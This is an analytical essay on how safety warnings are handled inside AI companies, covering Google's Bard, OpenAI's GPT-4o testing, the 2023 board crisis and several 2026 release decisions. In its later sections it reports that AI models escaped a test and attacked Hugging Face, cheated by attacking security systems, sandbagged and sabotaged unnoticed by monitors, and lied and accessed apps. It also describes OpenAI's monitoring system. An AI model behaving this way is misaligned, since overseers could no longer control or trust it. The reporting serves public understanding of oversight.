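Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, under heavy pressure to compete with ChatGPT. Two members of its Responsible Innovation team had reviewed Bard's risks and recommended against the release, according to two people who spoke to The New York Times that April. The same two people said that the team's director, Jen Gennai, altered their written review, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks.

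Gennai told the newspaper that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and added more risks to it. In a statement to Bloomberg, which published its own investigation that month, she said that she then sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, and that the group approved a limited experimental launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

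Gennai didn't deny that the recommendation had been removed, and she defended the removal by saying that the recommendation was outside the reviewers' remit. She and her critics disagree mainly about whether her version made the risks look smaller, which an outsider can't settle without both versions of the document.

Her position is reasonable in that a company may want reviewers to list hazards and executives to decide what to do about them, and a limited trial needs less caution than a full launch. But a list of hazards is a poor substitute for a recommendation. Every new product has a long list, and senior leaders who have never tested the product can't easily tell which items would worry an expert enough to stop the release. It is not known whether the senior leaders learned that both reviewers wanted to block it. This matters because, if they didn't, they had a longer list of hazards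 than before but no longer had the reviewers' recommendation.

Other Google employees did speak up. Bloomberg reported that one of them had posted a message in February calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it, and that nearly 7,000 people had seen the message. But the company's leaders may not have heard the same objection from the people whose job was to raise it.

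### Warnings that arrive after the date is fixed

A warning loses force as the launch approaches, even if nobody changes its wording. In the earlier release rule, a benefit of 1 and a harm of 50 gave a threshold for delay of 2%. Once the company has booked the launch event and promised the product to customers, releasing on time also avoids the losses from cancelling. If that raises the benefit to 3, the threshold rises to 6%. A researcher who puts the risk at 4% would have had a good argument for delay a month earlier but no longer does, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

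OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-known example. That July, The Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the events, that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. One of the three said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety. According to the site techyes, another representative, who asked not to be named, acknowledged that the company had squeezed the review into one week and said it was "just not the best way to do it". The Post adds that this representative thought a week had been enough to complete the tests. The admission makes this case stronger than most, because the company and its critics agree on the timetable.

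Accounts differ on whether the haste did any harm. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported in September 2024 that staff had worked 20-hour days for nine days, and that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's published safety assessment, from August 2024, rated the model's persuasion risk as "medium", a level at which its rules then allowed release. Even if the Journal's sources were right, the mistake was not catastrophic, but the tests could have produced a worse result after the model was already in use.

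In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, published on 29 September. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that the company added no further security measures. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, and the emails later came to light.

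The headline is slightly misleading, since the executives did answer the warning. They decided that the schedule mattered more, so better channels for passing messages upward wouldn't have helped. The article doesn't name the executives who answered the emails, or say whether Sam Altman or the board ever saw those emails. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved.

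OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and acted at once on flaws that outside researchers had found. He said that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. He didn't specifically address the two emails.

Some of the outside researchers remember things differently. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, said that his team's report of a serious flaw had stalled in OpenAI's official reporting programme. The same warning reached the right engineers only after he bypassed the people holding it up and wrote directly to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who responded well.

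The reporters saw the messages themselves, so it is fairly certain that the warnings existed. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The weakest part of the story is the implied causal link. The employees worried about monitoring, and the models later escaped, but nobody has shown that the measures the employees wanted would have prevented the attack.

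### Why the risk falls on individual employees

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people about how technology companies handle ethical concerns about AI from day to day. Most were current or former ethics workers, whose job was to find and reduce harms such as discrimination in AI products. Four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people for interviews, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants refused to be recorded.

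Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff but ran out of time, and almost nobody described open hostility. Managers set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training the model, when changes were expensive. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would back her team if it got in the way of a launch.

Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had no comparable number. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone manage this. The Challenger engineers had faced the same burden of proof and could not meet it. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff had built, and the intern had three bosses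 in three months.

Some interviewees softened their own warnings before any manager could. One said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This seems to have worked for her, and an engineer may well fix a flaw faster if it is described as a quality problem. But an executive who later reads about a quality problem won't know that someone thought it was a moral one.

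Ali and colleagues trace the personal risk to a lack of formal authority. Few of the companies made ethics reviews compulsory or let ethics staff insist on changes, so results depended on persuasion. Coworkers held an employee who pressed hard for a delay personally responsible for it, and her promotion could depend on the targets she was putting at risk. One interviewee, called Dave in the paper, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and saw no protection for doing so. Several interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups bore more of this risk, partly because those people felt most obliged to speak. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made international news.

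The sample was small and probably leaned towards people with complaints. The interviewees also dealt mostly with fairness in ordinary products at large companies, not with catastrophic risks. Unlike Dave, OpenAI's safety testers have a written framework and a formal advisory group to support them, but they also lack a veto, and their launch dates are at least as tight.

### Why a company can't simply install a safety culture

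Kroll and colleagues, who reviewed disasters from Chernobyl to the Boeing 737 MAX for lessons about AI, warn against treating it as a fix to tell everyone to speak up and praise those who do. They argue that a safety culture grows out of how people in an organisation already work, who has power and what managers reward. They share the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers talk about culture as if it were an operating system that someone could install. If a company adds a speak-up policy but keeps promoting people for shipping on time, its employees will probably stay as quiet as before.

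Appointing an official critic has similar limits. Experiments on group decisions have found that an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when the others know he is playing a part. Kroll and colleagues argue that a critic needs independence, access to the relevant information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. The Thiokol engineers had the information, and their managers let them argue for hours, but the engineers had no vote.

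One weakness of this literature is that its case studies start from disasters. After an accident, investigators can nearly always find someone who predicted it. They rarely look for engineers who gave equally firm warnings before flights that went well, so the case studies make warnings look more reliable than they are. Kroll and colleagues also dismiss the fear that AI could wipe out humanity, which many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic share. Their argument about lost warnings doesn't depend on that dismissal, since a manager can bury a report about a biased hospital algorithm as easily as one about a model that evades its monitors.

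Their most useful distinction is between letting people raise a concern and agreeing beforehand that a certain kind of concern will stop the work. Large internet companies make this kind of agreement about outages. Engineers and managers set an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate, and if a service uses it up, new features have to wait. Executives can usually overrule this, but they must then go through a formal review of what went wrong, which takes time and effort. Engineers therefore don't have to win the same argument under deadline pressure before each launch.

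The error budget works partly because an outage quickly costs the company money, so its leaders have their own reasons to respect the limit. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside, for example from regulators.

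## The 2023 fight over control of OpenAI

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its legal duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, which made it something close to an outside check on the company. On 17 November, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within a week he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board.

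The best evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Many of the people involved in the 2023 fight testified under oath at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict was on Musk's claims, so it doesn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

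### What the directors heard about safety reviews

Several complaints concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body whose job was to review powerful models before release. Tasha McCauley, an independent director, testified that Altman once told the directors that the safety board had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT when it had reviewed only one, Courthouse News reported. Helen Toner, another independent director, had earlier said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*.

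A false report of this kind can badly mislead a director even if every product turns out to be harmless. With the numbers from the earlier example of lost warnings, a director who believes all three variants have passed review will put the risk of each at 1.2%. If two of them never went to the reviewers, the risk for each of those two is still the original 10%, and the average across all three is about 7%.

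Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is better documented. The company ran it through its search engine, Bing, before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, described the incident at the trial, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Microsoft had first denied the story when The New York Times asked about it in June 2024, then acknowledged that small tests had used an early version of the model without prior review.

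Altman's part in the test remains unclear. Microsoft ran it, so the directors' grievance against him was that he hadn't told them. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that after a six-hour board meeting, an employee stopped one of the directors in a hallway and mentioned the test. Neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had brought it up during the meeting.

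The most contested complaint is about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department saw no need for the Deployment Safety Board to review a new model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she found his account did not match that of Jason Kwon, who ran the department. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. She also called the episode a "misalignment" between the two men, which leaves some room for a misunderstanding.

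Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati's account doesn't establish that, and neither does the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of seven hours of sworn questioning in October 2025. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, had included the episode in a memo to other directors. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against one, as he had believed Murati and never asked Kwon.

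The directors also complained about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said they learned of it on Twitter (Fortune, 2024), and she repeated this under oath. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of notice, according to the courtroom notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Zilis is close to Musk, and his lawyers represented her, but she and Toner agree on this point.

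OpenAI disputes the importance of the omission. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the launch was reckless, but it doesn't address Toner's conclusion that Altman's silence about the launch showed he did not want to help the board oversee him.

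### Candour, personal dealings and a research paper

Other grievances had little to do with releases. Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). In a September 2022 document, she had already told him that constant panic and changing priorities were causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, 2026).

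Toner also accused Altman of failing to tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while presenting himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI (Transformer, *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). Public filings confirm that the fund was in his name, but not that he misled anyone about it. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary. Zilis was worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and the nuclear energy company Helion, in which both Altman and Brockman had invested.

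In October 2023, Toner and two co-authors published a paper on how governments and companies signal their intentions. It compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Altman thought a director shouldn't criticise the company in public. Sutskever said in his deposition that the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and that he had at one point supported removing Toner from the board.

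The directors objected to how Altman tried to remove Toner from the board. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman misled another director about McCauley's intentions towards Toner. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker in December 2023 that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" but denied trying to manipulate the board. Both sides agree that he tried to remove Toner, but disagree about whether he lied to do it.

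### Whether safety was the cause

After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale investigated his dismissal, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary of findings OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the board had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it to.

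OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Taylor and Summers made up the committee that oversaw the review, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December, and both owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Zilis testified that she was troubled because she thought the law firm hadn't told the public what really happened. However, the findings did not entirely favour Altman. The review found that the old board's public statement was accurate, and Taylor told reporters that the board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

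WilmerHale's conclusion can be reconciled with the directors' testimony. The directors claimed that they couldn't rely on Altman to tell them whether anyone had checked GPT-4 Turbo's safety, and none of them has claimed that the model was too dangerous to release. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, testified that a board couldn't accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misrepresenting the need for one, even if the model was safe. His answer assumed that Musk's lawyers had described the facts correctly. If they had, the episode was both a breach of trust and a safety problem.

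Still, the directors were not trying to stop a particular release in November 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" and cited concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati, who supplied much of the evidence against him, said her concerns were "completely management related". So the case can't show how staff would react if directors dismissed a chief executive over an alarming test result and published it. Some of the people who opposed the board might have supported it in that situation.

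### The memo and the vote

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he said at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. He was more careful in his earlier deposition, saying that "planning" was the wrong word because removal wasn't feasible until late 2023. He was waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

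Three directors left during 2023 for unrelated reasons, which reduced the board to six. Altman and Brockman held two seats, and the other four belonged to Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Those four could outvote Altman and Brockman if they all agreed, but if one of them sided with Altman and Brockman, the vote would be tied at three each.

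After Sutskever talked to the three independent directors, at least one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

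Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email. He feared that it might leak, and that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear." Sutskever testified that he thought Altman should be dismissed.

Secrecy also meant that hardly anyone checked the memo. It included a claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has denied that it fired Altman. Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to other people at the company, but he didn't know whether they had. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't contacted the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred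 to him. He told her that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The memo could still be accurate. Murati later confirmed several of its themes under oath, and Toner and McCauley had their own complaints from years on the board. But three apparent witnesses to one incident might all be repeating Murati's account, and nobody had established how often this happened.

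On 16 November, the four directors signed the document dismissing Altman and named Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board. They told Altman the next day.

### From the dismissal to the return

The board's public statement, quoted by Fortune (2023), made a single accusation, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their ability to do their job. The directors gave no examples. They may have had good reasons, such as protecting Murati or avoiding a libel suit, but staff had to decide whom to believe without any evidence from the board.

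Altman's side was quicker to talk to employees. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Brockman resigned in protest. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had expected staff not to "feel strongly either way", a serious misjudgement by someone who worked with them every day.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, testified that he had no warning of Altman's dismissal and couldn't get clear reasons from the directors. He called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and then the rest of the staff, partly to keep them from joining Google or Musk.

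The directors were looking for new leaders at the same time. Sutskever recalled that over the weekend they discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors being "a lot more supportive", but the talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

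By then Murati was working for Altman's return. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and she told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Toner testified that Murati had shown no interest in telling her team how much her own complaints had contributed to the firing. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati's explanation was that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board hadn't followed a process anyone could trust.

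More than 750 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, three days after announcing Altman's dismissal, which he had sought for a year.

Staff had a financial reason to sign. Before Altman was fired, the investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, making a 0.01 percent stake worth $8.6 million on paper. Press reports said the firing had put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned. Nobody can tell from the signatures how much money mattered compared with loyalty to Altman, anger at the board or pressure from colleagues. Sutskever, who also held equity, testified that he wasn't worried about losing it, and his lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth.

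Toner told The Wall Street Journal that the company had also used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back (Fortune, 2023). She said a company lawyer had warned that the directors could be in breach of their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart.

### The right to dismiss and the power to make it last

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, explains why someone with formal authority, the right to decide, may not have real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's basic model, a boss can choose among several projects, some of them disastrous. She learns which project is best for her with probability E, and a subordinate learns which is best for him with probability e.

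If the boss is informed, she picks the option she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because their interests overlap enough that this is better for her than doing nothing. So although the boss can overrule him at any time, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the boss is informed and e is the probability that the subordinate is.

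A part-time board is in a similar position. Suppose the directors know enough to judge half of the important questions (E = 0.5) and the chief executive knows enough to judge 90% of them (e = 0.9). He then in effect decides 45% of them. If he keeps things from the directors and E drops to 0.2, his share rises to 72% without any change in the rules. This fits the complaints about ChatGPT's launch and the safety reviews. In the original model, the boss gets information through her own effort, whereas OpenAI's directors depended on Altman for much of theirs.

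The model explains less about the days after the vote. By 17 November the directors believed they knew enough and used their formal authority, but they then found it covered very little of what OpenAI needed to operate. They could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make researchers work for his successor. Microsoft owned the computers and had committed $13 billion to the company. Nadella told an interviewer during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". At the trial he said he had been talking about the technology, but Zilis took the remark to mean complete control.

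Microsoft's offer also made it much less attractive for the directors to let OpenAI collapse, which a board could in principle do as a last resort if it thought the company had become dangerous. Sutskever testified that when executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, which had the computers and the rights to OpenAI's technology, they would probably have built much the same models there without a nonprofit board's oversight.

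The directors still had leverage because Altman couldn't return to OpenAI without their consent. They obtained an independent investigation, and Altman and Brockman at first stayed off the board. Taylor and Summers joined D'Angelo on the board, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. In March 2024, after WilmerHale finished the investigation, Altman returned to the board and three new directors joined.

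Microsoft's influence over the choice of new directors is disputed. The jury saw text messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed candidates. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Nadella had confirmed personally vetting and approving the new members, according to California Insider. Discussing candidates gives a major investor influence but not a right to approve them, and Toberoff was arguing his client's case. Campbell, the former safety employee, worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. She left in 2024, as did Sutskever and many others.

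### Whether better preparation would have worked

A simpler explanation is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. They also didn't foresee that firing him would destabilise the company. The staff who signed the letter also attacked the process and objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days.

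On this view, the directors should have hired a law firm first, checked the memo's claims, secured Murati's public support and prepared an explanation with examples. They could easily have written a fuller statement in advance and asked Murati before the vote whether she would defend the decision to employees. Toner testified that Murati didn't want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. The directors expected her to provide that legitimacy herself, and each side seems to have been waiting for the other.

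But an inquiry would have increased the risk that Altman found out. Sutskever's memo mentioned at least six people whom he or the directors could have questioned. If each had a 10% chance of alerting Altman, the chance of at least one alerting him would be 47%. Altman could then have tried to win over one of the four directors, which would have been enough for a tie. Sutskever's fear was reasonable, given that Altman had recently tried to remove Toner.

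Murati wanted Altman back even though she knew the complaints about him better than almost anyone. She had supplied many of them, and she told Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons". Her case is therefore the best test of whether a clearer explanation would have been enough. Lack of information can't explain her choice, though the board's poor process may have contributed to it, as she said. Publishing the entire memo would not have eased her fear that the company would fall apart.

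Preparation might also have eased that fear. If Murati had defended the decision on the first day and Nadella had promised to keep working with whoever was in charge, staff would have had less reason to expect a collapse. Their threat to leave was strong partly because they expected their colleagues to leave too. That expectation formed over one weekend, while the board said almost nothing and Altman's side could point to Microsoft's job offer.

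Even so, good preparation would have needed the cooperation of Murati, Microsoft and a large part of the staff, and any of them could have refused. The board could vote to remove Altman without them, but it needed their support to keep him out.

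## Releases that were delayed or cancelled after internal objections

Stopping one product should be easier than replacing a chief executive, because the company keeps its leaders and can sell something else. In 2026, OpenAI shelved an erotic version of ChatGPT, slowed its most capable model for several weeks and cancelled that model's first update. Employees or advisers had objected beforehand in at least two of these cases, but their objections may not have been the reason OpenAI acted.

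### When an objection deserves the credit

Suppose the tester in the invented case objects on Monday and the company postpones the release on Thursday. Her objection may have caused the delay, or the company may have been short of computers and would have postponed anyway.

An objection can only have caused a decision that came after it, and the order of events is the easiest thing to check. But companies often announce a decision well after making it, so an objection raised before the announcement may still have come after the decision. People also tend to remember having doubts once a product has failed, so a dated email is better evidence than a recollection.

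The company's stated reasons should also match the objection. If the tester complained about the disabled log and the company cites the log, she probably had some influence. A match is stronger evidence of influence when the reason embarrasses the company, since the company could have given a more flattering one.

Finally, the objection should explain the decision better than the usual alternatives, which are cost, technical failure, a change of strategy and government pressure. This is hard to judge when several causes were each strong enough alone. If the safety team and the finance team would each have stopped a product on its own, removing either objection would have changed nothing, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither mattered. The best clue is often what changed shortly before the decision. If executives had heard an objection for months and kept going, the objection alone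 doesn't explain why they stopped when they did.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer sexually explicit conversations to adults. He wrote that OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out and wanted to "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely.

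The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises the newspaper's findings. OpenAI's advisory board had warned that explicit chats could lead users to form unhealthy emotional attachments, with serious effects on their mental health. One adviser said that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Some employees also asked how the feature fitted OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity.

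The engineers had their own problems, with age checks and with filtering. OpenAI wanted software to estimate each user's age instead of checking identity documents, and in internal tests the software was wrong about 10% of the time. That rate is for users in general and could be higher or lower for minors, but at 10% the software would treat 100,000 of every million minors as adults. OpenAI had also trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.

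The advisers objected early enough to have influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve the feature. On 16 March, nine days before the shelving was reported, OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, described their warnings and the age-check failures and linked them to the earlier delay. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments before making a product decision, which matches what the advisers said.

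But there are strong rival explanations for OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". TechSpot points to Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok was banned in some regions after it produced undressed images of people, including minors. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, the same week, as it turned towards business customers and away from what it called "side quests".

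The safety objections and failed tests probably explain the delays, while the change of strategy explains why OpenAI gave up on the feature in March instead of delaying it again. If so, the critics still contributed a good deal to that outcome. If OpenAI had launched the feature in December as planned, people would already have been using it when investors had doubts, and it would have been much harder to withdraw.

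By then, OpenAI had dismissed one critic of adult mode, Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president in charge of product policy. She was fired in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that the company's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). Reports relayed by TechSpot said that the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

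The same checks apply to a charge of retaliation. She objected before the company dismissed her, which fits either retaliation or coincidence. The stated ground is unrelated to adult mode, and a colleague's specific complaint is a serious alternative explanation. Nobody can settle the matter without seeing the complaint and what the company did to investigate it. Her former colleagues probably couldn't tell why she was dismissed either, and they were in the same position when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that October. They saw a prominent critic of the feature lose her job while the company still planned to launch it, which could have made them more cautious whatever the true reason.

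### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

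Under the "cannot rule out" standard, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not show that the model was below the threshold. The Challenger engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe, but a tester who wants to slow a release under this standard only has to show that the evidence is inconclusive.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run ten days later. Many other Astra workloads were idle until engineers could move them to better isolated computers. OpenAI wrote that the slowdown had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

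OpenAI also added a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. With this rule, as with error budgets at internet companies, staff don't have to argue for a pause while everyone is in a hurry.

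On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra but limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The release came 27 days after the first announcement. It is less clear how long the delay lasted, because OpenAI had not published a launch date.

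OpenAI's stated reasons fit the threshold very well. It cites test results and the framework, but names no employee who argued against the release. Testers may have pressed for a delay, or they may have just reported their results and left the decision to be made under the framework. The case is therefore good evidence that a written threshold can slow a release, but it does little to show that internal dissent can.

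OpenAI also gave the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the wider slowdown, although it said that Astra had not been involved. The Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which suggests that nobody ordered it, though a company that expects a government review has a reason to act first. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. If he is right, staff influenced the decision partly because they could leave.

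The Hugging Face attack may also explain why OpenAI fixed a problem in August that it had earlier left alone. Two employees had emailed a warning about monitoring before the attack, but executives put the schedule first. In the August post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, and it extended the coverage. This sounds like the gap the employees had described, though nobody has confirmed that it is. If it is, the executives acted only after a public disaster, even though the employees' argument had been just as good before it.

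A threshold can also help leaders who want to go ahead with a release. OpenAI itself decided whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and once it judged that they were, its cybersecurity rule no longer blocked the release. Its evidence was mixed. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

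However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, conceded that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. Transformer noted that Astra was also remarkably aware of being evaluated and might have been pretending to behave. That makes its zero attempts at cheating less reassuring. An employee who wanted to hold Astra back because it was harder to monitor could have pointed to a measured result, but OpenAI cited no monitorability threshold that Astra had to meet.

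### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, it confirmed that it had cancelled the release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would carry out without human help.

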